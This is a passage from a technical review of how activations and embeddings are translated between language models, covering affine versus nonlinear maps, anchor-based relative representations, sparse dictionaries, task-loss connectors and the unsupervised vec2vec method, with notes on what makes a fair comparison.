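### Large differences in one direction only

The gap in functional fidelity differed between the two directions, although the gap in R² was similar. Kotama and colleagues stitched the two models together with each kind of map and tested the results on two sets of multiple-choice science questions, ARC-Easy and SciQ, where guessing gives about 25%. RWKV alone scored 61.8% on ARC-Easy and 67.0% on SciQ, and Pythia alone scored 65.3% and 81.0%. Each cell below gives the percentage accuracy with the adapter, then with an affine map.

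| Layers run in the first model | RWKV into Pythia, ARC-Easy | RWKV into Pythia, SciQ | Pythia into RWKV, ARC-Easy | Pythia into RWKV, SciQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 59.6 / 41.9 | 70.9 / 47.5 | 62.2 / 60.2 | 69.2 / 69.6 |
| 9 | 59.0 / 43.1 | 67.7 / 49.1 | 57.3 / 56.0 | 64.6 / 68.0 |
| 17 | 48.6 / 34.8 | 54.5 / 35.9 | 57.5 / 57.5 | 68.0 / 69.6 |
| 25 | 47.0 / 39.4 | 51.1 / 42.7 | 59.6 / 59.2 | 69.9 / 68.2 |

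From RWKV into Pythia, the adapter was 8 to 23 percentage points better than the affine map. From Pythia into RWKV, the differences ranged from 3.4 points in favour of the affine map to 2.0 in favour of the adapter. R² would not have predicted this pattern. It also does not explain why accuracy from RWKV into Pythia falls as the switch comes later, since the adapter's R² stayed between 0.555 and 0.575 at the four switching points.

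The results on WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles, also depend on the direction. With five layers of Pythia followed by 27 of RWKV, and 512 tokens of context, perplexity (lower is better) was 45.0 with the adapter and 21.7 with an affine map. RWKV alone had a perplexity of 11.3. On Alpaca the two maps were nearly equal, at 3.85 and 3.86.

Kotama and colleagues had refitted the affine map to WikiText, while the adapter had seen only Alpaca, so the comparison does not show that the nonlinear map overfitted to Alpaca and the affine one did not. Separating the effect of the map's form from that of its training text would require an affine map fitted on Alpaca and tested on WikiText, or an adapter retrained on WikiText. The researchers report neither test, and note that the comparison is unfavourable to the adapter.

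When translating from RWKV into Pythia, the adapter did at least as well on WikiText as the refitted affine map at every switching point and context length. This is the study's best evidence for the adapter, because the affine map had the advantage of familiar text. The stitched model still performed poorly, with a perplexity of 93.9 when it switched after five layers, compared with 16.2 for Pythia alone.

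### Removing the nonlinear part

Kotama and colleagues also tested the adapter's nonlinearity by multiplying the output of each nonlinear block by a factor α before adding it to the block's input, and lowering α from 1 to 0. Accuracy fell by 11 to 40 percentage points in all 16 comparisons. For translation from RWKV to Pythia, R² fell from 0.56 to −0.41, and in the other direction it fell from 0.58 to −0.30. R² was even lower at α = 0.25 than at α = 0.

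In the same paper's results for Pythia into RWKV, an affine map did almost as well as the nonlinear one. With a switch after five layers, the nonlinear map reached 62.2% on ARC-Easy and a separately fitted affine map reached 60.2%. Removing the nonlinear part of the trained map cut accuracy to 31.8%, but this doesn't show that the conversion needs a nonlinear map. The nonlinear blocks had presumably learned much of the linear part of the conversion, since nothing in the loss confines that part to the other matrices. Removing the blocks removes their linear contribution too, and the remaining matrices were never trained to work without it.

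Kotama and colleagues likewise state that their intervention does not show that connecting the two architectures requires a nonlinear map, and that they did not train a linear adapter on the same objective. They also do not attribute the difference between the two directions to nonlinearity, because the maps in the accuracy tests differed in objective, data and regularisation. All the results come from a single training run on one pair of models.

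### A network that gained nothing

Zhou, Salhan and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training*, kept more of the conditions equal. They used nine small language models, each trained on a different language, and gave them translations of the same sentences. They represented each sentence by a weighted average of the activations at its tokens. For each pair of languages, they had about 5,000 sentence pairs and used 80% of them to fit a rotation, an affine map and an MLP with one hidden layer, minimising squared error for all three.

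At the final layer, the mean squared error on held-out sentences was 0.689 for the rotation, 0.439 for the affine map and 0.456 for the MLP. The MLP did no better than the affine map, and perhaps slightly worse, although it was flexible enough to represent that map. Its hidden layer was as wide as the activations, so with large enough offsets in b₁ every hidden unit would stay positive on the data, and the network would be affine. Training on about 4,000 sentences did not produce this better solution.

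The comparison still was not quite even. Zhou and colleagues chose the affine map's ridge penalty from a wide range of values on a validation set, but list only one learning rate and one weight decay for the MLP. With better tuning, the MLP might have matched or slightly beaten the affine map. The result is therefore evidence that an MLP offers no easy gain on a few thousand pairs, but not that the best possible map between these models is affine.

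Zhou and colleagues also tested whether the nearest held-out activation to each converted vector belonged to the correct translation. The rotation found the right sentence 88.7% of the time, the affine map 81.4% and the MLP 80.9%, even though the rotation had the largest squared error of the three. They suggest that the rotation does better because it preserves all angles, while the other maps reduce their squared error by shrinking some directions more than others, which distorts the angles used for retrieval.

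The rotation also did better in a functional test. Zhou and colleagues took the English model's activation for a country name, rotated it, and inserted it into another language's model at the name of a different country. This raised the probability of the inserted country's capital in 66% to 85% of cases, depending on the language. Random vectors with the same mean and covariance as the source model's activations did so about half the time. The affine map did worse than the rotation despite its lower squared error, and the researchers left it out of the main comparison.

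*Relating the Neural Representations of Vocalized, Mimed, and Imagined Speech* (2026) found a similar reversal when reconstructing the sound of sentences from recordings of brain activity. A neural network's reconstructions correlated better with the true sound, but a linear decoder better preserved the differences between sentences.

### A network that gained a lot

Heo, Shafipour and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Model KV Cache Transfer in LLM Families*, found a case where a network helped greatly. They converted keys and values, two vectors that each attention layer computes from the activation at every token and stores for use at later tokens. If a larger model can use a smaller model's stored vectors, it does not have to process the whole text itself. They measured retention, which is the receiving model's accuracy with converted vectors as a percentage of its accuracy with its own.

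With a linear map fitted by ridge regression, four of six model pairs retained 73% to 98% on average over five benchmarks. The other two pairs, both from the Ministral 3 family with the 14B model as the receiver, retained only 42% and 44%. On HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most plausible continuation of a passage, these two pairs retained 59% and 68%. Replacing the linear map with an MLP raised their HellaSwag retention by up to 37 percentage points.

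Heo and colleagues attribute this to the direction of the errors. An attention head multiplies a query vector by each stored key to set how much weight each token gets. An error in a key changes these weights if it lies along a common query direction, but an error of the same length at right angles to all the queries has no effect. According to their analysis, the MLP moved its errors into directions that don't affect attention. R² depends only on the total size of the errors, so it can't reflect such a change. Over 12 evaluations, retention on HellaSwag had a correlation of −0.20 with R² and 0.57 with the similarity between the attention outputs from converted and native vectors.

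If this explanation is right, a linear map trained on the receiving model's predictions, as in the tuned lens, might also have moved its errors into harmless directions.

Kvedaras and Rasymas (2026), in *Translating KV Caches Between Hybrid-Attention Language Models*, provide some evidence that this works. They fitted linear maps by least squares, then trained them further with self-distillation. The receiving model predicts the next token once from its own stored vectors and once from the converted ones, and training reduces the KL divergence between the two predictions. For two Qwen3 models of 8 and 4 billion parameters, the resulting answers were as good as the receiving model's own. The method also worked for some pairs of models whose attention layers store compressed vectors in place of keys and values. From Kimi-Linear-48B to Kimi-VL-A3B, no task score differed measurably from the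 receiving model's own, although this result comes from a single training run.

These experiments show that a linear map can reach native quality when its loss depends on what the receiving model does with the vectors. They do not establish what went wrong with the Ministral pairs, because Kvedaras and Rasymas tested other models.

### The same network without the nonlinearity

Replacing a linear map with a neural network usually changes other things too, such as the optimiser, the use of early stopping, and the addition of a hidden layer that may be narrower than the input. *Mind the Gap* (Han, Cho and colleagues, 2025) used a simple control to separate the effect of these changes from that of the nonlinearity. The study predicted the brain activity of three people listening to podcasts in a scanner from a language model's activations on the same podcasts. It compared ridge regression with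 an MLP that had one hidden layer of 256 units, and the control was the same MLP without the nonlinear function between its two layers.

Without that function, the two layers reduce to a single affine map:

W₂(W₁h + b₁) + b₂ = (W₂W₁)h + (W₂b₁ + b₂)

The output of the matrix W₂W₁ can vary along at most 256 directions because the signal passes through 256 hidden units. This restriction alone can help when data are scarce, since it leaves fewer numbers to estimate. The table shows the average percentage of variance explained when the maps predicted 512 summary components of the brain signal. The right-hand column shows the results with activations from Whisper, a speech-recognition model, added.

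| Map | Text features | Text and audio features |
|---|---|---|
| Ridge regression | 3.56 | 3.87 |
| Two layers without the nonlinearity | 3.67 | 4.10 |
| Two layers with the nonlinearity | 3.79 | 4.29 |

With both kinds of features, the MLP beat ridge regression by 0.42. The control accounts for 0.23 of this, so more than half of the apparent benefit of a nonlinear map did not come from nonlinearity. With text features alone, the control accounts for about half. The remainder may not come from nonlinearity alone, because Han and colleagues also left two training aids, dropout and batch normalisation, out of the control.

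The audio features improved the control by 0.43, two to four times as much as the nonlinearity improved either column. The additional data therefore helped more than the more complex function, though it is unclear whether the same would hold between two language models. When the maps predicted each point of the brain image directly, without the summary components, the MLP did worse than ridge regression with either set of features. Han and colleagues attribute this to overfitting, since there were 80,000 to 90,000 points to predict.

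The effect of sharing parameters between layers can also be mistaken for a benefit of nonlinearity. In *Learning Cross-Model Activation Alignments with Explicit Many-to-Many Layer Maps*, Sudakov, Bar-Shalom and colleagues (2026) built translators for 42 pairs of language models. One of their baselines matched layers by relative depth and converted them with a matrix followed by a small GELU network. Another matched layers the same way but fitted a separate linear regression for each. They measured how often the correct activation was the nearest one to the converted vector. Average success rates for groups of model pairs ranged from 69% to 76% with the GELU baseline and from 54% to 63% with the linear regressions.

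However, Sudakov and colleagues trained on at most 1,030 conversations and used one activation per layer from each. Activations in these models have more than 1,030 coordinates, so each linear regression had fewer examples than coefficients per output. The GELU baseline used the same matrix and network for all layers, which gave it many times more examples to learn from. Those extra examples might explain much of the difference, and a linear map shared across layers would have had them too.

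The same researchers also tried the most flexible option, an MLP that takes in all layers of the source model as one long vector. In principle it could have imitated any other variant of their method that they compared, but it did worse than all of them because the extra flexibility hurt with so few examples.

The form of the network can matter more than its size. *MERLIN* (2025) connects a multilingual text encoder to a language model, and reports an experiment that varied only the mapping between them. A linear map and a network with one hidden layer both gave modest accuracy on mathematics problems in several languages. A network with two hidden layers and a skip connection, which adds a layer's input to its output, did best. Adding a third hidden layer lowered accuracy by 1 to 2 percentage points. A skip connection lets the network start close to a linear map and learn only a correction.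 The adapter of Kotama and colleagues also had one, but the MLP of Zhou and colleagues did not, so it had to learn the linear part from scratch.

### What a fair comparison has to hold equal

The cleanest design is to train the same network twice, once with its nonlinear function and once with the identity in its place. Both versions should have the same training pairs, loss, hidden width, regularisation and stopping rule, and equal tuning effort. For *NinaXander*, this would mean retraining the adapter without GELU on the same loss. Normalising the latent vectors is also slightly nonlinear, so both versions would have to either keep that step or omit it.

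This comparison isolates the nonlinearity, but it may use a poor linear map, since least squares can find the best affine solution exactly and a training run may stop short of it. A researcher should therefore also include a ridge map with a well-chosen penalty, and keep the better of the two linear scores. Another option is to fit the ridge map first, freeze it, and train a network g on what is left over:

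f(h) = Mh + b + g(h)

This map reduces to the affine map when g is 0, so any improvement over the affine map on held-out data is due to g, provided that the ridge map had enough data. To check this, the researcher can refit the affine map on half the pairs. If it does better with all the pairs than with half, it has not reached its limit, and some of the network's advantage may disappear with more data.

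The held-out texts should include a kind of text that neither map was fitted on, and both maps must be tested under the same conditions. If one map has been refitted to the new text, as in the WikiText test, the other should be too. If the difference between their scores is small, several training runs are needed, because a network's score depends on its random starting weights.

Both maps also need testing inside the receiving model, where Zhang and Xin's linear map failed despite its high R². They concluded that training should optimise how the receiving model uses the converted vectors. Oozeer, Nathawani and colleagues ran such a test in *Activation Space Interventions Can Be Transferred Between Large Language Models* (2025), with affine maps as the control for their learned maps. They replaced one layer's activations in the receiving model with converted ones and, as Sudakov and colleagues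 describe, measured how much its next-token predictions changed. A network and an affine map should both be tested this way at the same layers, with the activations fully replaced. A weak blend leaves most of the receiving model's own activation in place and can hide the difference between the maps.

Finally, a researcher can measure how much of a network's advantage over a linear map comes from its capacity to memorise. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) does this for linear and MLP probes that read a word's grammatical form from activations. It also gives each word a random label and trains the same probes on those labels, which they can predict only by memorising words. Selectivity is a probe's accuracy on the real labels minus its accuracy on the random ones. Suppose an MLP probe scores 95% on the real labels and 40% on the random ones, while a linear probe scores 93% and 20%. The MLP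 has higher accuracy on the real labels but lower selectivity, 55 points against 73.

The same idea would work for maps between activations. One could assign a random vector to every word and fit both maps with these vectors as targets instead of the receiving model's activations. Held-out texts contain mostly the same words, so a map can score well on them by memorising each word's vector. If the network beats the affine map by as much on this task as on real activations, better memorisation would be enough to explain its advantage.

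## What do further reference points, layers, models and labels add to a map?

Most of the comparisons so far changed the form of the map and kept its data the same. The alternative is to add data: examples that serve as reference points, more layers, more models, or labels.

Such auxiliary data can raise a map's score either by constraining the map, which means ruling out wrong translations of what the source model holds, or by teaching it answers, which means letting it output content that the source model does not hold. In the earlier case, the source model records France but not its capital. Further activations from texts about France constrain the map because they show more precisely how the model records the country, while labels that name the capital teach the map to add "Paris". Scores on new texts about France can rise in both cases, but a map that learned capitals from labels cannot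 add the capital of a country that was missing from them.

### Reference points

An anchor is an example that both models process, such as a sentence or a photograph. Moschella, Maiorca and colleagues (2022), in *Relative representations enable zero-shot latent space communication*, describe each activation h by its cosine similarity to the activations a₁, …, a_k that the same model computes for k anchors:

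r(h) = (cos(h, a₁), …, cos(h, a_k)), where cos(h, a) = h·a / (‖h‖‖a‖)

This relative representation has k coordinates regardless of the model's width. A classifier trained on one model's coordinates can therefore take another model's as input without a fitted map between the two.

Suppose two anchors have the activations (1, 0) and (0, 1). The vector (1, 1) lies at 45 degrees to each, so its coordinates are (0.71, 0.71). If a second model rotates all these activations, the angles stay the same and so do the coordinates. If it stretches the first axis threefold instead, the vector becomes (3, 1), the first anchor becomes (3, 0), and the coordinates change to (0.95, 0.32). Shifting every activation by (1, 1) also changes the coordinates, to (0.95, 0.95), but subtracting each model's mean activation before computing them would prevent this.

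The two anchors are ordinary paired activations, (1, 0) with (3, 0) and (0, 1) with (0, 1), so they are not additional data in themselves. They contain enough information to correct the stretch, because only one linear map fits both pairs, and it correctly sends (1, 1) to (3, 1). The method uses only a few pairs and trains no parameters, but it assumes that models differ only by a rotation, a reflection and an overall change of scale.

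Moschella and colleagues tested the method on TREC, a set of questions sorted by type. Classifiers had an average F1 score of 88 on coordinates from the language model they were trained with and 76 on coordinates from a different one. They scored 21 on unconverted activations from a different model. Anchors unrelated to the task worked nearly as well as related ones. An English classifier of product reviews scored 83 on Spanish reviews with translated reviews as anchors, and 79 with sentences from Wikipedia.

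These results show that converting activations with anchors is better than not converting them. In *Latent Space Translation via Semantic Alignment*, Maiorca, Moschella and colleagues (2023) compared the anchor method with maps fitted directly to the same anchor pairs, using about as many anchors as the activations had coordinates. The table gives the classifiers' average accuracy on activations from other models, and the last column gives their accuracy on activations from their own model.

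| Task | Relative representation | Affine map | Rotation | Own model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 (photographs, 100 classes) | 0.30 | 0.68 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| TREC (question types) | 0.36 | 0.82 | 0.79 | 0.87 |
| DBpedia (encyclopedia topics) | 0.16 | 0.66 | 0.66 | 0.78 |

The directly fitted maps did much better in every row. The assumption about angles does not explain the difference, because a rotation makes the same assumption. Maiorca and colleagues rescaled each coordinate before fitting the maps in the table, which can correct some stretching, but the rotation still scored 0.68 on CIFAR-100 when they scaled every activation to length 1 instead. A more likely cause is that the cosines vary too little. Activations in transformers often share a large common component, so every activation has nearly the same angle to a given anchor, and small errors can hide the differences.

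Adding pairs would probably improve the direct maps further. On CIFAR-100, an exact least-squares fit without an offset scored only 0.62, while the affine map trained by gradient descent scored 0.68. The missing offset should explain little of this difference, because the researchers had already centred the activations on the anchors. The exact fit probably overfitted, since it had about one pair per coordinate.

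Another drawback of relative representations for interpretability is that a language model's later layers can't use a list of similarities without retraining, because they were trained on activations in the model's own coordinates. *The Geometry of Meaning in Neural Manifolds* (Maiorca, 2026), a doctoral thesis on both approaches, includes a method called inverse relative projection, which converts the similarities back into a model's own coordinates.

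### Repairing the stretching failure

Svendsen, Jakobsen and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Relative Representations with Learned Anchors and Whitened Inner Products*, replaced cosine similarity with a measure that takes account of how the activations vary:

s(h, a) = (h − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (a − μ)

Here μ is the mean and Σ the covariance matrix of the model's own activations. Suppose the first model's activations in the example have mean 0, variance 1 along each axis and no correlation between the axes. The coordinates of (1, 1) are then (1, 1). After the stretch, the variance along the first axis is 9, so the first coordinate is still 3 · 3 / 9 = 1, and the second is also unchanged. Any other invertible affine map of the activations also leaves the coordinates unchanged. In practice the researchers pull Σ slightly towards equal variance in all directions to make its inverse more stable, so the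 invariance is only approximate.

For a fixed anchor a, s(h, a) is an affine function of h, so translating through these coordinates is no more flexible than using an affine map. It does allow the translation to use more data, because each model's μ and Σ can come from activations that have no counterpart in the other model.

Svendsen and colleagues also replaced single anchors with weighted averages of many examples. They learned the weights once and used them for every model, so that quirks in how one model represents one example would partly cancel out. They then tested whether the coordinates of a sentence in one language model were closest to those of the same sentence in another. From GPT-2 to TinyLlama, the success rate was 1.7% with random anchors and cosine similarity, and 95.7% with learned anchors and the new similarity. In a separate test on image classification, the new similarity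 often did worse than cosine when the anchors were random, and learned anchors made little difference when used with cosine, so the improvement depended on combining them.

The baseline throughout was the method that had performed worse than affine maps in the experiments of Maiorca and colleagues. In the image experiments, Svendsen and colleagues found that performance levelled off once they used roughly 5 to 15 shared examples per coordinate to learn the anchors. That many pairs would also be enough to fit a regularised affine map directly. They didn't test one, so the gain over such a map is unknown.

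Anchors may be most useful when pairs are very scarce. *Connecting Neural Models Latent Geometries with Relative Geodesic Representations* (2025) replaces cosine similarity with geodesic distance, the length of the shortest path along the curved surface on which the data lie. One experiment used only five anchors with image autoencoders, networks that compress an image and then rebuild it. The researchers matched 10,000 examples between two autoencoders by their distances to the anchors and fitted a map to the matches. The rebuilt images looked better than those from a map fitted to the five anchors alone. However, the evidence consists of example images, and five pairs are very few for fitting any map.

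### Further layers

A source model may compute something at one layer and remove it at a later one. If layer 5 adds a vector v to the activation and layer 15 subtracts it, no map from layer 20 can recover v, but a map that also takes in layer 10 can. In an appendix, Bello and colleagues propose predicting one layer of the receiving model from all layers of the source model:

h_B = Σᵢ Mᵢ h_A(i) + b

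The map is still affine, since it only adds up one matrix product per source layer. For two layers, it can be rewritten as

M₁h(1) + M₂h(2) = (M₁ + M₂)h(1) + M₂(h(2) − h(1))

The difference h(2) − h(1) is the update that the model computed between them. A map that includes all layers can weight each update separately, while an ordinary map can only use their sum.

Bello and colleagues justify the formula by assuming that both models use the same features, and that the source model's layers together determine all of them even if no single layer does. This is a weaker assumption than that one source layer contains everything in the receiving layer. They did not train the map, which they say takes a lot of computation, so its gain over a pairwise fit is unmeasured. Between Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, a map from 20 source layers to one receiving layer would need about 165 million coefficients.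 Neighbouring layers also have very similar activations, which makes their separate weights hard to estimate. Sudakov and colleagues trained the nearest example, a network that took in all source layers at once, and it did worse than their simpler variants.

Even a successful map of this kind could mislead a researcher who wants to know what a particular layer contains. In the example above, a reading of v would be true for layer 10 of the source model but false for layer 20.

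Cross-attention is a more flexible way to combine activations. As Flamant, Ghai and Shimizu (2026), in *The Bicameral Model*, describe it, the 2024 system CALM by Bansal and colleagues uses cross-attention to join two frozen models, meaning that training leaves the models' own weights unchanged. In general, cross-attention computes a query q from the receiving model's activation, and a key k_t and a value v_t from the source activation at each token t. It then returns a weighted average of the values:

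Σ_t w_t v_t, with w_t proportional to exp(q·k_t)

An ordinary map converts one activation at a time. Cross-attention can draw on any position the receiving model can access, which could help if the two models store the same fact at different tokens or split the text differently. The values are usually linear in the source activations, and the nonlinearity comes from the attention weights. These weights also depend on the receiving model's activations, so the same source activations can produce different translations in different contexts. If such a system does better than a pairwise affine map, the cause could be the extra positions, the extra layers or the nonlinear weights. A useful control would fix the attention weights in advance and train only the matrices that compute the values.

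### Further models

Translating between every pair of five models, in both directions, takes 5 × 4 = 20 maps if each direction has its own map, but only five encoders and five decoders if the models share a latent space, as in the NinaXander adapter.

If all encoders and decoders are affine, the combined map from model A to model B is also affine, so it can't fit the training pairs for A and B better than a direct least-squares map. It could do better only on new texts, and only if the other models reduce estimation error. For example, if four models each record the same quantity with an independent error of variance 1, their average has an error of variance ¼, making it a less noisy target for training an encoder than any one model's value.

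Svendsen and colleagues made such a measurement. They learned anchors either within single models or with an additional loss that pulls different models' coordinates for the same example closer together. They never used the model under test to learn the anchors. In a sentiment task with a separate language model for each of five languages, learning across models improved the score for all 20 combinations of one language's model with another language's classifier, by an average of 2.1 points. For 12 combinations of image models, the average gain was only 0.7 points. These gains are relative to other learned anchors, not to a pairwise affine map.

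Adding models can also train an encoder to supply information that its own model does not record. Suppose that two of three models record a country's capital and the third records only the country. Training that pulls the three latent vectors together rewards the third model's encoder for producing the capital as well. Even a linear encoder can do this for the countries in the training data. Anyone who reads the shared vector would then wrongly conclude that the third model recorded the capital. Averaging removes errors that differ between models, but it can also remove real differences in what they record.

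### Dictionaries as a shared space

A dictionary of sparse features can also serve as an intermediate space. Bello and colleagues used one trained only on the source model, Gemma-2-2B. A sparse autoencoder converted each activation into the strengths of its features, and an affine map converted those strengths into an activation of Gemma-2-9B. On the same ten million tokens, the validation loss was 5.44, compared with 5.94 for an affine map from the activation itself. Steering with converted features also worked better for the three behaviours they tested: writing in capitals, mentioning dogs and writing in French.

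This is a held-out gain over a pairwise affine fit, but the dictionary did not add information about the text, because the autoencoder computes the feature strengths from the activation alone. The autoencoder's encoder makes the map nonlinear by setting most features to zero, so the whole conversion amounts to a neural network whose first layer comes from the dictionary. The affine part also has about seven times as many coefficients as the ordinary map. Replacing the dictionary with the same number of random nonlinear features would show how much of the 8% reduction in loss was due to the dictionary.

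Researchers also train one dictionary on several models at once. A crosscoder, which Lindsey and colleagues introduced in 2024, computes one list of feature strengths from several activations and uses a separate decoder to rebuild each activation. Bello and colleagues note that researchers have used crosscoders to compare a base model with its instruction-tuned version. A universal sparse autoencoder instead gives each model its own encoder and is trained to rebuild every model's activations from the features computed from one model's activation.

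A universal sparse autoencoder needs only the source activation to translate it, while a crosscoder trained on two models normally takes in activations from both. A feature in the crosscoder's list may therefore come entirely from the receiving model, and a researcher who used that list to describe the source model could be wrong even if the crosscoder rebuilt both activations perfectly. A universal sparse autoencoder can still learn to predict a feature that only the receiving model has, just as the encoder in the example learned to predict the capital.

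A researcher could test whether joint training improves translation by training one dictionary on the two models alone and another of the same size on those two plus several others. Both dictionaries would need the same texts and the same amount of tuning, and a pairwise affine map fitted on those texts would serve as the baseline.

### Labels and task loss

Labels allow a researcher to train a map without using the receiving model's own activations as targets. The researcher inserts the converted activation, runs the rest of the receiving model, and adjusts the map to reduce the error in the final output. In *Towards a Learning Theory of Representation Alignment*, Insulla, Huang and Rosasco (2025) write this error as the average of

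ℓ(g_B(f(h_A)), y)

where g_B is the later part of the receiving model, y is the correct answer, and ℓ measures the error. They compare the lowest average that any allowed map can reach with the receiving model's own error.

If g_B is linear, a low error reveals nothing about the receiving model. Suppose that it computes a single score, g_B(h) = w·h, and that a direction u in the source model predicts the label well. The linear map f(h_A) = w(u·h_A)/‖w‖² then gives

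g_B(f(h_A)) = (w·w)(u·h_A)/‖w‖² = u·h_A

Training can thus turn the combined model into any linear classifier of the source activations, whatever w is. Its performance then measures how well the source activations predict the label. Insulla and colleagues reach the same conclusion more generally. For nonlinear later layers that can amplify small differences only up to a limit, they derive an upper bound on the additional error. The bound depends on how closely the similarities between examples in one model match those in the other. This result is theoretical and does not measure how much labels improve a map in practice.

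Image-to-language connectors are a common use of this kind of training. A connector converts an image encoder's output vectors into vectors that a language model can take in alongside word vectors. The language model has no activation for a photograph, so there are no paired activations in the usual sense. Developers therefore train the connector on captioned images, so that the language model predicts each caption from the converted vectors. Merullo and colleagues used a linear connector in 2022. The first LLaVA, an open image-and-text model, also used one, and its successor LLaVA-1.5 used a network with one hidden layer.

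To find out whether a network helps, a researcher needs to train both kinds of connector on the same captions with the same language model. The *MERLIN* experiment did this for a text encoder, and a small network did best. An image encoder might give a different result, because its vectors may be less like the language model's usual inputs.

Training on captions constrains a connector, because the words have to match the image, but the connector also learns what captions usually contain. Suppose that 80% of the captions for beach photographs mention the sea. If the encoder records a beach but not whether the sea is visible, the connector lowers its loss by making the language model mention the sea about 80% of the time. The caption will often be correct even though the encoder did not record that detail. A more flexible connector can learn more specific associations, such as mentioning tourists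 when a beach has umbrellas.

Maiorca and colleagues fitted maps between image encoders and text encoders on matched examples, without the caption loss. Classifiers trained on text then worked surprisingly well on images. The text encoder's vector for an example may still contain details missing from the image, so this training can also teach the map to add those details. But the training target is another model's vector, so no one has to supply a correct answer.

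### How much can a trained interface do without a source model?

The Bicameral Model includes a control that measures what training on a task can teach. Flamant and colleagues joined two frozen copies of a Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters. The primary copy reads a question and writes the answer, while the auxiliary copy can use a calculator but never sees the question as text. At each token, the interface converts an activation from one layer of each copy and inserts it at one layer of the other. It blends the converted activation into the receiving copy's own, as Armstrong and colleagues did, but a gate sets the strength of the blend. The translator f is a small neural network, and another small network computes the gate, a number between 0 and 1, from the receiving copy's activation. Training adjusts only these networks, using correct answers and correct calculator calls. The interface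 is closer to an ordinary one-layer map than to cross-attention, though its strength varies from token to token.

On arithmetic, the primary copy alone answered 36.2% of the questions correctly, and the best joined pair answered 96.5%. Flamant and colleagues then removed the auxiliary copy and trained the interface to convert the primary copy's activation and feed the result back into the same copy. This version scored 48.0%, so about 12 of the 60 percentage points gained could come from training the interface, without a second model or a calculator. The remaining 48 points are good evidence that the auxiliary copy contributed, although the 96.5% is the best result from 890 layer choices. The main comparison has no affine translator, so it does not show whether f had to be nonlinear.

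Flamant and colleagues also tried the identity map, which can work here because both copies have the same coordinates. They trained the gates and small adapters inside the frozen models. This version scored 84.2% on arithmetic, less than the learned translator, but it did better on reworded word problems unlike the training data. There it scored 22.2%, compared with 17.1% for the best learned translator and 12.8% for the primary copy alone. The researchers suggest that the learned translator, being more flexible, fitted the training data more closely and transferred less well. But these scores come from single runs, and a similar identity version had a standard deviation of 3 points between runs.

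Another experiment, on logic puzzles, shows how strongly the result can depend on the training examples. After equal training, a joined pair solved 48.3% of the puzzles in a public benchmark when its training data included clues in the benchmark's style, and 10.3% when it didn't. Without those clues, the pair still solved 81.1% of new puzzles of the kind it had trained on, so testing only on such puzzles would not have revealed the weakness.

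In another test, the primary copy read multiplication problems with factors drawn at random between 1 and 10 million. The primary copy alone scored 0%, while pairs joined by the identity and by a learned translator both reached 99.9% accuracy. Training could have taught the interface how to pass on numbers, but the factors in each new problem were random, so the auxiliary copy could only have obtained them from the primary copy's activations.

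## Can a map be learned without paired activations?

The maps described so far were trained on paired activations or correct outputs. A map can also be trained on two unpaired sets of vectors, provided that both models arrange the same kind of data in nearly the same shape. The researcher then looks for a map that aligns the two shapes, without knowing which points correspond.

Suppose two models each store four texts at the corners of a square, (1, 1), (1, −1), (−1, −1) and (−1, 1), and the researcher does not know which text is at which corner. There are 24 ways to match the corners of one square to those of the other. Eight of them, the four rotations (including no turn at all) and the four reflections, preserve all the distances, so the researcher cannot tell from the distances which of the eight is right.

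If both models also store a fifth text at (0.5, 0.2), its distances to the four corners are 0.94, 1.30, 1.92 and 1.70. No two are equal, so only one match preserves all the distances. If the fifth text were on an axis of symmetry, for instance at (0.5, 0), two matches would preserve them.

A map can also align the two figures exactly and still match the wrong texts. If the second model stored the fifth text at (−0.5, 0.2) and the other four where they were, its figure would be a mirror image of the first model's. A reflection would then make the figures coincide but match every corner to the wrong text, and we couldn't detect the mistake from the unpaired vectors.

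### How vec2vec works

Jha, Zhang and colleagues used this idea to translate text embeddings in *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (2025). A text embedding is a single vector that an encoder model computes for a whole text, so that texts with similar meanings get similar vectors. The paper's method, vec2vec, learns from one encoder's embeddings of one set of texts and another encoder's embeddings of an entirely different set.

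An input adapter A₁ converts an embedding x from the first encoder. A backbone T, which both encoders share, turns the result into a vector in a shared latent space, and an output adapter B₂ converts that vector into the second encoder's space. An embedding y from the second encoder goes through A₂, T and B₁:

F₁(x) = B₂(T(A₁(x))) and F₂(y) = B₁(T(A₂(y)))

The components are neural networks with skip connections and a smooth variant of ReLU, so the whole map is nonlinear. Training minimises a weighted sum of four terms.

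Reconstruction requires an embedding to survive the trip into the latent space and back to its own encoder's space. With R₁(x) = B₁(T(A₁(x))) and R₂(y) = B₂(T(A₂(y))), the loss is the average of

‖R₁(x) − x‖² + ‖R₂(y) − y‖²

This discourages the adapters from discarding information, but it does not relate the two encoders to each other.

Cycle consistency requires that translating an embedding into the other space and back again returns the original:

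‖F₂(F₁(x)) − x‖² + ‖F₁(F₂(y)) − y‖²

This term is a substitute for the missing pairs, because each embedding serves as its own correct answer.

Vector space preservation keeps the relations between texts the same before and after translation. For embeddings of length 1, equal dot products mean equal distances, so the loss averages this quantity over all pairs i, j in a batch:

(xᵢ·xⱼ − F₁(xᵢ)·F₁(xⱼ))² + (yᵢ·yⱼ − F₂(yᵢ)·F₂(yⱼ))²

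Jha and colleagues instead print a formula that compares xᵢ·xⱼ with F₂(yᵢ)·F₂(yⱼ). Since x and y come from different texts, that version would penalise even a perfect translator, so they presumably intended the formula above.

The adversarial term uses discriminators, networks that learn to tell real embeddings from translated ones. A discriminator D gives the probability D(v) that a vector v is real. In the standard form of this loss, training adjusts D to raise the average of

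log D(y) + log(1 − D(F₁(x)))

and adjusts the translator to lower it. The translated embeddings, taken as a group, should end up distributed like real ones. vec2vec has a discriminator for each encoder's space and two more for the latent space, where they push the two encoders' latent vectors towards the same distribution.

Without the distance term, a flexible translator could match the square's corners in any of the 24 ways, and the reverse translator could undo the match. Reconstruction and cycle errors would be zero, and no discriminator could distinguish the translated corners from real ones. The distance term rules out 16 of these matches. The remaining eight satisfy all four terms equally well, so only an irregularity in the data, such as the fifth text, can distinguish between them.

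### What vec2vec achieved

Jha and colleagues trained vec2vec on 64-token passages from Natural Questions, a set of search queries with answers from Wikipedia, using a different set of a million passages for each encoder. Their main experiment covered all 20 directions between five encoders with 109 to 278 million parameters. E5, GTE and Stella build on BERT, GTR on T5, and Granite on RoBERTa. For 82% to 100% of the texts, depending on the direction, the correct embedding was the closest to the translation among 8,192 candidates.

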